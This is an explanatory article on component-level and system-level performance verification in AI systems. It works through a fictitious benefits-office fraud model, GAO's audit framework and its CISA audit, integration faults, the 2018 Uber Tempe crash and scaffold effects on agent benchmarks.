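# Component-level and system-level performance verification in AI systems

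## What counts as a component, and what counts as the system?

Component-level performance verification means checking that one part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets its own stated objective. System-level performance verification means checking that the combined parts meet the objective of the whole system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, states this distinction clearly in its accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

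A component is any part with its own defined task, such as a trained model, a data feed, a decision rule, or a screen where staff read results. The system is those parts combined and put to a particular use. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a self-parking car. A model that recognises objects well is not enough to make the car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

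### A benefits office

A government office that pays income-related benefits might use four parts in sequence to catch claims that misstate the claimant's income. A document reader, itself a trained model, extracts incomes from scanned payslips and bank statements. A risk model uses those incomes and the claim form to give each claim a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a misstatement is more likely. A threshold, a one-line rule, picks every claim that scores above a set value. A caseworker reviews each picked claim and decides whether to pay or refuse it. The office pays all other claims without review.

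To test the risk model, the office needs claims for which it already knows the truth. Suppose investigators have gone through 1,000 past claims and found 100 misstated and 900 correct. Staff type in the incomes by hand, so that mistakes by the document reader cannot disturb the test. With the threshold at 0.7, the (fictitious) counts come out like this:

| | Picked | Not picked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
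| Misstated claims | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Correct claims | 70 (false positives) | 830 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier gives each answer for each true case. Several metrics follow from it, a metric being a defined quantity with a stated procedure for measuring it:

- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the test sorts correctly: (80 + 830) / 1,000, or 91%.
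- Precision is the share of picked claims that really are misstated: 80 / 150, or 53%.
- Recall is the share of misstated claims that end up picked: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that end up picked: 70 / 900, or 7.8%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures here, because a rule that picked no claims would be 90% accurate. Precision and the false positive rate both concern correct claims that are picked, but they have different denominators. Nearly half of the picked claims can therefore be correct even though fewer than one in twelve correct claims is picked. Precision also depends on how common misstatement is. If only 10 claims in 1,000 were misstated, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 9%.

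The risk model outputs scores, so it has no confusion matrix until a threshold turns those scores into picks. Suppose the office lowers the threshold and now picks 95 of the misstated claims and 205 of the correct ones. Recall rises to 95% and precision drops to 32%, although the model hasn't changed. The statement "the risk model has 80% recall" therefore describes two components, the model and the threshold.

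### Verification, validation and audit

If the office had written down beforehand that recall must reach 75%, the test above would be verification. Xia and Zhu define verification as confirming that a model or system meets specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it meets the intended uses and expectations of its users. The risk model would pass verification but fail validation if it reached 75% recall by finding misstatements of a few euros while missing the large ones.

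Professions use "verification" and "validation" differently. Xia and Zhu point out that machine-learning developers use "model validation" more narrowly, to mean scoring a freshly trained model on a dataset set aside for that purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" more broadly, to mean confirming any specific claim or property, such as how much computing power a company used in training. In what follows, verification means checking against a stated objective, and validation means checking fitness for the intended use.

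An audit may use the same 1,000 claims and the same arithmetic as a developer's own test, but it covers more. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a methodical examination of evidence by a qualified party, covering an organisation's records and activities as well as its technology. It is meant to provide assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor at the benefits office would check whether the percentages add up, but would also want to know where the 1,000 claims came from and who decided which were misstated.

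The other difference is who does the audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) separates internal audits, which an organisation's own auditors carry out for quality control and to prepare for regulators, from external audits by independent firms, researchers or public bodies. It reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Brundage and colleagues explain that a developer racing to release a product has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the product is safe enough. But outsiders often see only the public product, while the developer's testers can look inside, so an independent auditor with poor access may know less than the people whose claims the auditor is meant to check. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. Their proposal concerns the most capable AI models, but an auditor of a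 benefits office that bought its risk model from a vendor would face the same problem.

### Where does the model stop?

The distinction between component-level and system-level verification depends on where a component ends and the rest of the system begins. People disagree about that boundary for the model, the component that matters most. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions of "AI system" but far fewer of "AI model". They also traced a long series of borrowed definitions back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose own use of "model" has changed over time.

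In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment in which the system works, while a separate element, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD merged the two. Its new diagram put "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, though the accompanying text still defined the model as a representation. The OECD's 2024 document calls the model a "core component" that the system uses to make inferences from inputs, and Sun and colleagues list five competing descriptions of the model within that document. These changes affect whether the benefits office's threshold counts as part of the model. It falls outside the model under the 2019 text, because a cut-off value represents nothing in the world, but inside it under the 2022 diagram, where the model covers the whole path from input to output.

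ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines a "model" as any physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data. This is broad enough to include a printed table of average incomes. The standard defines a "machine learning model" as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data, which fits the risk model much better. An "AI system" is an engineered system that produces outputs such as recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. These definitions may change, since ISO is developing two amendments to the standard.

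The EU AI Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This closely follows the OECD's latest definition. Under Recital 97 of the Act, models are essential components of systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act does not define "AI model", only a subtype, the general-purpose AI model. Sun and colleagues argue that this gap causes trouble because the Act places different duties on providers of high-risk systems and providers of general-purpose models. A company that alters a product needs to know whether it has altered the system or the model.

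Their own proposal is deliberately narrow. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects everything. In a chatbot, the model includes the weights and any small trained add-on that adjusts them. The operator's standing instructions, the database the chatbot consults and the setting that controls how random its answers are fall outside the model.

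Under this proposal, the benefits office has two models, the document reader and the risk model, because each has trained parameters and can work alone. The threshold belongs to the configuration. However, Sun and colleagues wrote the definition for neural networks, and a risk model may well be a simpler statistical formula. Filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs are hard to classify even when the model is a neural network. A trained filter also has trained parameters, and their table counts such filters as part of the model in some cases, but their discussion of EU law always treats output filters as system-level parts. They also leave open whether the tools an AI agent can call belong to the system.

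There is no agreed line between component and system, so companies draw their own. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filtering. The question also came up in a Shanghai court, which in September 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the capacity for sexual content belonged to the language model, which they had taken from another company. The court looked instead at what they had added around the model, including their changes to the chatbot's standing instructions and their configuration of its safety constraints.

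### The case for giving up on the isolated model

One response is to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than try to separate out the core model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argue that isolating the core model will become steadily less practical, because developers often do not disclose how their products work inside and the parts may not be separable. They also argue that it will become less informative, because a score for the bare model does not represent a product that runs with instructions and tools.

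They acknowledge two drawbacks. The intelligence that a tester credits to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Questions about historical events, for example, no longer test memory once the system can search the internet for the answers. Auditors have a further problem, because they often have to find out which part went wrong, and a single score for the whole system is little help with that. The argument is also weaker when the parts are easy to separate, as the benefits office's threshold is from its risk model.

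There is evidence that a language model's performance depends a good deal on its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn the model into an agent. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models inside three scaffolds each, on the same tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on the harder of two levels, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the difference, rather than how the scaffold organised the work. Even with these caveats, each score in the experiment is for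 a model inside a particular scaffold, not for the model alone.

Scaffolds also don't help every model equally, so there is no simple way to correct for their effect. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 180 observations across three models and four scaffolds. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top of the scale on one measure but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. With so few observations per combination, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o.

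A workable compromise is to draw the line between component and system according to the purpose of the test. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) proposes holding the scaffold fixed and reporting it when comparing base models, and documenting it as part of the system being tested when comparing finished agents.

### Moving the boundary

The benefits office faces the same choice. Suppose it requires recall of at least 75% and a false positive rate of no more than 5%. The first test drew the boundary around the risk model and the threshold. The office now widens the boundary to include the document reader, and feeds in the original scans instead of hand-typed incomes. Misread figures push some correct claims over the threshold and some misstated ones under it, so the system picks 70 misstated claims and 110 correct ones.

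The office then widens the boundary again to include the caseworker, though whether staff belong inside it is a separate question. The caseworker opens the 180 picked claims and clears 90 of the 110 correct ones and 10 of the 70 misstated ones. The office therefore refuses 20 correct claims and 60 misstated ones.

| Inside the boundary | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
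| Risk model and threshold | 80% | 7.8% | 53% | 91% |
| Document reader, risk model and threshold | 70% | 12.2% | 39% | 86% |
| All of these and the caseworker | 60% | 2.2% | 75% | 94% |

The office meets the recall requirement only at the narrowest boundary and the false positive requirement only at the widest. At the boundaries in between, it meets neither. The risk model and the threshold are the same in every row.

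The word "positive" also changes meaning in the table, from a claim picked for review in the first two rows to a claim refused in the last. A false positive delays an honest claimant when it leads to a review and denies them the benefit when it leads to a refusal, so a 5% limit that is strict for reviews may be lax for refusals. An office that quoted the 80% from the first row as the recall of its whole claims process would make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part as enough to judge the whole. In this office, the error would hide 20 misstated claims in every 1,000.

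## What does an auditor check at each level?

An auditor who wants to catch the benefits office's mistake needs evidence about each part and separate evidence about the whole. GAO's 2021 framework lists what to ask for, grouping 31 practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Nine concern performance, four for components and five for systems.

### Where the list came from

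GAO started with a two-day forum in September 2020, at which 23 experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations discussed how to oversee AI. Its staff also read the literature and interviewed auditors, developers, lawyers, data scientists and civil liberties advocates. GAO listed a practice if at least two sources had noted its importance, and forum participants then checked the draft. This method gathered informed opinion about good management, but did not test whether agencies that follow the practices have systems that make fewer mistakes.

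Each practice comes with questions for the agency, documents for the auditor to collect, points to review in them, and people to interview. GAO based these procedures on the types of evidence in the Government Auditing Standards, the rulebook for audits of US government programmes.

GAO describes components as "technology assets", meaning hardware and software that apply mathematical algorithms to data. This description excludes the caseworker, whom GAO covers only at the system level, in a practice on human supervision.

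GAO also wants agencies to trace requirements from the mission down to the component that fulfils them. The benefits office would have to show how its aim of catching misstated claims led to a recall target of 75%, and how that target led to a limit on how many payslips the document reader may misread.

### Checking the parts

Performance is the third principle, so GAO numbers its practices from 3.1. The first four apply to components.

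| Practice | The auditor collects | The auditor reviews | The auditor interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Documentation | Descriptions of the model and non-model components | Whether the components suit the available data, and whether the agency trained and tuned them appropriately | Developers and programme managers, on whether the components suit the system |
| 3.2 Metrics | Performance plans, component specifications and metrics | Whether the metrics fit the agency's goals and constraints | Programme managers and developers, on the same point |
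| 3.3 Assessment | Models, code, settings, training methods, and records of tests and data quality checks | Data quality against the original test plans, and the results of test cases that the auditor runs | Data scientists, engineers, developers and programme managers, on how the components perform and interact |
| 3.4 Outputs | Model outputs, business rules and predictions | Whether the outputs fit the programme's objectives, legal duties and values | Lawyers, compliance officers and technical staff, on how the agency complies with the law |

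The catalogue under practice 3.1 has to include parts that are not models. At the benefits office, that means the threshold of 0.7. The auditor would ask how staff chose it and whether they tried other values. If the catalogue left the threshold out, a reader could not tell that the 80% recall figure depends on it.

In Practice 3.2, GAO calls for metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible". It does not define these terms there. It comes closest in explaining the next practice, where it wants agencies to document their test plans so that auditors and other outsiders can reasonably reproduce the results. GAO also wants component metrics to cover bias, equity and other effects on society, as well as accuracy, safety and security. The auditor asks who chose the metrics and why. A benefits office that reported only accuracy, the least useful measure for its claims, would have trouble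 justifying that choice.

Practice 3.3 involves the most hands-on work. The auditor obtains the models and runs test cases through them to check whether the results are reproducible and to measure accuracy, precision and recall. At the benefits office, the auditor would rerun the 1,000 claims through the risk model with the threshold at 0.7 and expect it to pick 80 misstated claims and 70 correct ones. The auditor also looks for edge-case tests, which use values at the extremes of what a program expects, such as a claimant with no income.

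All of this requires access to the model. Experts at the forum thought that agencies should give outside assessors a copy of the model or its code. But GAO acknowledges that vendors do not always reveal how their software works, so an agency may not have a copy to give.

A component can do well on these tests and still produce output that doesn't suit its surroundings, which practice 3.4 addresses. Suppose the risk model ranks claims well, but far fewer than 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are misstated. The scores would still work with a threshold, but they would mislead a caseworker who read 0.8 as an 80% chance of misstatement.

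### Checking the whole

The other five practices apply to the system.

| Practice | The auditor collects | The auditor reviews | The auditor interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Documentation | Records of performance tests, metrics and methods | Whether the records clearly define the metrics and the tests that came before deployment | Technical staff, on methods, metrics and outcomes |
| 3.6 Metrics | Performance plans, system specifications and metrics | Whether the metrics fit the system's goals and its particular use | Programme managers and developers, on whether the metrics fit the goals |
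| 3.7 Assessment | Test methods and test data | Whether the agency tested enough to ensure performance and robustness and to detect bias | Technical staff, on whether the tests were appropriate and sufficient |
| 3.8 Bias | Plans for reducing bias, performance outcomes, and relevant laws and standards | Whether performance differs between populations, and whether the agency's remedies worked | Technical staff, lawyers, policy officers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates, on the same points |
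| 3.9 Human supervision | Supervision procedures, workload assessments, test plans and descriptions of users' experience | Whether the system gives people accurate information that they can interpret | Developers, designers, programme managers and test users, on whether the degree of supervision is appropriate |

Documentation, metrics and assessment appear at both levels, and GAO words the metrics practice identically in both. The assessments differ more, because at system level the agency must also show that the system is "sufficiently robust". GAO wants agencies to test repeatedly as they combine the components, under a wide range of operating conditions. It suggests using data unlike any the system has processed before and deliberately trying to make the system fail. For the benefits office, this could mean testing with blurred scans, a new payslip layout and forged bank statements. GAO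 also asks, at system level only, how far the people affected by the system can test it and give feedback.

GAO tells auditors to run something themselves under only one of the nine practices, 3.3. At system level, they examine the agency's own tests and judge whether the agency did enough. An auditor who followed only these procedures could confirm that the risk model and threshold have 80% recall. But if the office had never tested the system with real scans, the auditor could report that its testing was insufficient but would not know that recall drops to 70%. GAO may treat the two levels differently because running a whole benefits process requires scans, working connections between programs and caseworkers' time.

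GAO also treats bias unevenly. Its text on practice 3.2 lists bias among the component metrics, but none of the component procedures has the auditor compare results between groups of people. That comparison is in practice 3.8, which covers the system. GAO suggests measuring accuracy separately for each demographic group, because a model that is accurate overall can still make errors more often for some groups. Its example is facial recognition, which in US government tests generally worked better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

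Comparing groups only at system level makes causes harder to find. If the document reader often misread payslips in one language, a system test could show that speakers of that language got worse decisions, but not that the document reader was the cause.

Human supervision has no equivalent among the component practices. GAO says an agency may need closer supervision where an output could have serious consequences, for example for someone's civil rights. At the benefits office, the workload assessments would help the auditor judge whether the caseworker had time to review every picked claim properly.

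### No pass mark

GAO sets no numerical threshold for any of the nine practices, such as a minimum recall or a maximum difference between groups. It says that metrics depend on the use, and a single figure for both facial recognition and benefit claims would make little sense. Each agency therefore has to set its own pass mark. An auditor can ask the benefits office to justify its 75% recall target and object if the reasons are poor, but cannot point to a figure in the framework that the office has missed.

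GAO's ratings under the framework do not fill this gap. The five ratings, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", depend on how many of the relevant questions an agency has addressed with evidence, so an agency with a mediocre but well-documented system can get the top rating.

### A detector at CISA

In February 2024 GAO published an audit that applied the framework to a small piece of software at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that passes information about cyber threats between governments and companies in real time. Some submitted reports contain names, email addresses or other personal information unrelated to the threat. The audited component, Automated PII (personally identifiable information) Detection, flags possible cases so that an analyst can remove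 the unnecessary details before CISA shares the report.

GAO had planned to audit two tools that the department listed in its public inventory of AI. Ten months into the audit, CISA staff said that one of them, which scores how trustworthy a threat report is, was not AI.

For the remaining tool, GAO chose 11 practices that were relevant to it and suited an early stage of AI adoption. CISA fully implemented four, implemented five to varying degrees and did not implement two.

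| Rating | Practices |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Stakeholder involvement, technical specifications, compliance, human supervision |
| Mostly implemented | Clear goals, component documentation |
| Partially implemented | Roles and responsibilities, monitoring plan |
| Minimally implemented | System documentation |
| Not implemented | Data sources, data reliability |

This table includes only three of the nine performance practices, and two of those concern documentation. GAO left out practice 3.3, which involves test runs, and relied on documents and interviews. The ratings therefore show how well CISA could account for its work, not how much personal information gets past the detector.

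**Component documentation.** CISA had recorded what problem the detector was meant to solve, and had compared the speed and accuracy of several language-processing products before choosing one. It had also recorded a change to the screening rules. Staff at first reviewed every submission with possible personal information, but there eventually were too many, so CISA began sending them only submissions with more than one type of it. GAO found that CISA had documented how rule changes reduced false positives, meaning harmless data that the detector mistook for personal information. A stricter flagging rule can also let more personal information through, which a count of false positives does not measure.

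Evidence of optimisation was missing. CISA supplied screenshots in which changes such as extra memory went with shorter processing times, but GAO could not verify that these came from work to speed up the detector. GAO does not elaborate, but a screenshot alone seldom shows who changed a setting, on which software and why. A senior official replied that the department's acquisition processes had not required such records, and that the detector was older than the federal guidance on AI. GAO pointed out that the detector had been changed as recently as May 2022.

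**System documentation.** CISA gave GAO five test reports and seven "tickets" that documented changes. Three reports covered the wider sharing system, and a fourth covered the function analysts use to review flagged material. Only the fifth contained performance tests of the detector itself, and CISA ran those after deploying the 2018 version. GAO therefore had no record of how CISA tested that version before deployment. CISA also had not documented the detector's limitations or any corrective action, and GAO warned that outsiders might be unable to reproduce the results.

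This finding depends on where GAO drew the system boundary. The detector is a component of the sharing system, but GAO applied a system-level practice to it and so gave little weight to tests of the sharing system. If GAO had drawn the boundary around the whole sharing system, the same three reports would have been evidence at the right level, and GAO would have had to ask whether those tests exercised the detector. The narrower boundary makes sense for a tool whose failure could expose private data, but an agency preparing for an audit needs to know in advance which boundary the auditor will use.

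**Data.** CISA had no record of where the data used to develop the detector came from. Officials told GAO that the data may have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. They considered it adequate but knew of no assessment of its reliability. The people who developed the detector were no longer available. CISA keeps records for three years, and the department dates the original development to 2015. A rule to keep development records for as long as a tool is in use would have prevented this gap in the records.

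**Monitoring.** CISA had a monitoring plan for the sharing system, but it included no procedures or schedule for the detector. Officials said they do not write specific plans for smaller components. They had other checks, including tests with synthetic data to confirm that the detector still worked. A plan for the whole system is a poor substitute for a plan for the detector, because the system can deliver reports on time while the detector misses more and more of the personal information in them.

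The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It said CISA would document how it optimises the detector, write test plans and add the detector to the monitoring plan. It also said CISA would document the sources of the development data, although officials had told GAO they no longer had access to that data. GAO's web page for the audit lists all eight recommendations as open, which means GAO has not confirmed what the department has done, though the department may have done some of the work.

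### The European white paper

The national audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote guidance before GAO did. They published a joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to the *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* by Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office. The five drew on their experience of auditing conventional software projects, on pilot audits of machine learning and on research, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office. The UK's National Audit Office reported in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many machine-learning models in public decision-making but expected more.

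The white paper covers only machine learning in public administration, while GAO's framework covers AI systems in general. GAO has the auditor divide a system into components and then examine the whole, whereas the European auditors begin with the algorithm and work outwards. INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* explains that AI models tend to be part of larger IT systems, so an audit of the model also needs elements of an ordinary IT audit.

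GAO cites the white paper as its source for the suggestion to measure accuracy for each demographic group. Riksrevisjonen now uses the white paper together with a Dutch framework that also covers simpler algorithms. One of its questions is whether an agency's risk analysis included the surrounding IT environment and data preparation as well as the application itself.

### GAO's use of the framework in 2025 and 2026

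GAO has since used the framework more often as a source of principles than as a full checklist. In *Veterans Affairs*, GAO director Harris (2025) repeated the definitions of the two levels to a House subcommittee and recommended the framework to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had reported 229 uses of AI in 2024, up from 40 the year before. Harris did not rate the department on each of the framework's practices.

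In March 2026 GAO used the framework in a dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, over what counts as one use of AI. The IRS had put two tools for programmers into a single inventory entry. One translated code between programming languages, and the other was a chatbot that answered questions about code. GAO cited the framework's principle that agencies should evaluate an AI system by separating it into components with clearly different functions. IRS officials objected that the tools served the same "use case scenario", and that their definition allowed several models in one use case. But the team responsible confirmed that the tools ran independently. GAO has the better argument, because a mistranslated line of code and a wrong explanation are different failures, and a combined assessment could hide either.

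A second disputed entry covered a tool the IRS had developed to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now used it to choose returns to audit for suspected noncompliance. GAO wanted a separate entry for each setting because the benefits and risks could differ, while the IRS considered them a single use with a single goal. If the tool is the component, each unit has built a different system around it, and good results in the research programme do not show how well it performs in the other two units.

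Staffing limits how much of this checking agencies can do. Ariga (2023), GAO's chief data scientist, warned a Senate committee that agencies would find it hard to manage AI responsibly without the necessary skills. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025, after its AI governance team lost staff. The agency agreed to all eight recommendations GAO made in 2026.

GAO also applies the framework to its own use of AI. GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) lists the framework among the key governing documents and commits GAO to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits. GAO does not yet place itself at the top level of a three-level maturity scale in any area. Its remaining work includes creating its own rules for documenting data sources, although it had criticised CISA for having no record of where CISA's data came from.

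## Why can a system fail when every component passes its test?

A component test fixes the conditions around the component, such as the data it receives and the time it has to respond. In the finished system, other components set those conditions. An integration fault is a failure caused by how components interact, even when each one meets its own specification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers that all work as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

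### How components interfere with each other

The simplest integration fault is an input unlike anything in the test data. The benefits office tested its risk model with hand-typed incomes, and recall fell from 80% to 70% once the document reader supplied them. The document reader could still pass its own test. Suppose it must read 98% of figures correctly, and it does, but most of its mistakes are missed decimal points that turn a monthly income of €1,850.00 into €185,000. The test counts each of these as one error, the same as a misreading by one cent. The risk model never received such an income during its test, and it may give the claim a score close to 1.

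Errors in different components can also coincide. Suppose the office adds a second document reader and has staff check every payslip on which the two readers disagree. Each reader misreads 5 payslips in 100, but not the same ones, so staff check 10 and catch every error. The vendor then retrains the second reader on the same data as the first. It now misreads only 3, but the first reader gives the same wrong figures for those 3. Staff check only the 2 payslips on which the readers still disagree, so 3 errors in every 100 payslips now go undetected, even though the second reader's accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%.

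An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes how improving one model can make an ensemble less accurate if that model's remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. Components adapted from the same general base model may also share its mistakes, in which case multiplying their error rates would understate how often they fail together.

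Time limits and thresholds can suit one component but not the whole system. Suppose the document reader is allowed 60 seconds, but the program that calls it waits only 30 seconds and then records the income as zero. Both meet their specifications, but a long bank statement takes 45 seconds to read, so claimants with the most paperwork appear to have no income. The office's threshold has a similar problem, because the same value picks a larger number of correct claims when the incomes come from scans.

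Components can also exchange data in the wrong format or with the wrong meaning. If the document reader supplies monthly incomes and the risk model expects annual ones, every figure is correct and every claim looks wrong. Sculley and colleagues warn against passing plain numbers between components, because a bare 0.7 could be a threshold or a multiplier. AI agents make similar mistakes in ordinary language. In a run recorded by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, an agent that operated a phone did not tell its supervising agent what format a username needed. The supervising agent did not ask, and its logins kept failing until the whole task failed. (An LLM is a large language model.)

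Changing one component can alter how others behave. Sculley and colleagues at Google call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model uses its inputs in combination, so a change to one input can affect how much the others matter. In one of their examples, a model learns from a wrongly calibrated input and adjusts to the error, so correcting the input later can make its predictions worse. In the benefits office, the document reader might have always left overtime out of incomes. An update that fixes this would raise the reader's score on its own test, but the risk model, which learned from the lower figures, would start to flag correct claims from people who work overtime.

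Sculley and colleagues also warn of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. If the housing department had quietly started using the risk scores, an update that helped the benefits office could disrupt housing decisions, and no test at the benefits office would reveal it. Their paper draws on engineering experience rather than experiments, so it explains how such faults happen but not how often.

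### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the vehicle detected her early but still hit her because of the combined behavior of several components, most of which worked as designed.

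Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects around the vehicle. Software then classified each object, predicted its path and planned the SUV's movements. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

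| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
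| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The software predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and its likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

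Each time the software changed the woman's classification, it lost the record of her steady walk across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to register movement, it assumed that she was a vehicle or a bicycle following the left lane. Both errors made her appear to be out of the way. The software had no built-in goal for pedestrians of crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The changing classifications and the lost movement history together prevented that prediction.

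The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, although the SUV could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. In such emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay because a false alarm could cause a violent, unnecessary manoeuvre.

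The delay used up 1 of the remaining 1.2 seconds. When it ended, the software could not brake hard enough within its limits to prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake at that limit to make an unavoidable impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

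Removing the delay might not have been enough to prevent the collision. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, which was longer than the time left. Earlier braking would still have reduced the impact speed.

The SUV also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems could operate only separately. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands from the two systems.

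Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with a standard car of the same model and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

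Whether each component "passed" depends on what its requirements were.

| Part | Requirement or design | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect objects | Met: detection came 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures |
| Classification | Identify the object | Not met: the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian |
| Path prediction | Use goals and earlier positions, but discard the positions after a reclassification | Worked as designed, but predicted the wrong path |
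| Emergency response | Wait one second, then brake hard only if this can prevent the collision | Worked as designed |
| Volvo's braking | Stay off while Uber's system drives | Worked as designed |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Not met |

So not every component did its job in the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. But classification errors are common in driving software, and a safer system would have tolerated this one. Path prediction and the emergency response would have passed a verification test against their written designs but failed validation, because the intended use included streets where people cross outside crosswalks. Uber knew about this risk, since it trained its operators to expect such pedestrians.

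After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, and removed the delay. It also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for braking commands, so that the two companies' systems could run together. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of its software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber had changed several components at once, the simulation does not show which change would have been enough.

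### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers who study AI agents can separate components more cleanly than accident investigators can, because they can keep the language model fixed and change only the scaffold, as Starace did. Several of the papers call the scaffold a "harness".

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of website tasks, Anthropic's Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better in the SeeAct scaffold. Scaffolds designed for a specific benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, including in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software repairs.

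The logs also recorded interface faults. One benchmark required agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and mark it as false in a separate field. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark graded the explanation as wrong. An update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds because two models no longer accepted a setting the scaffolds used.

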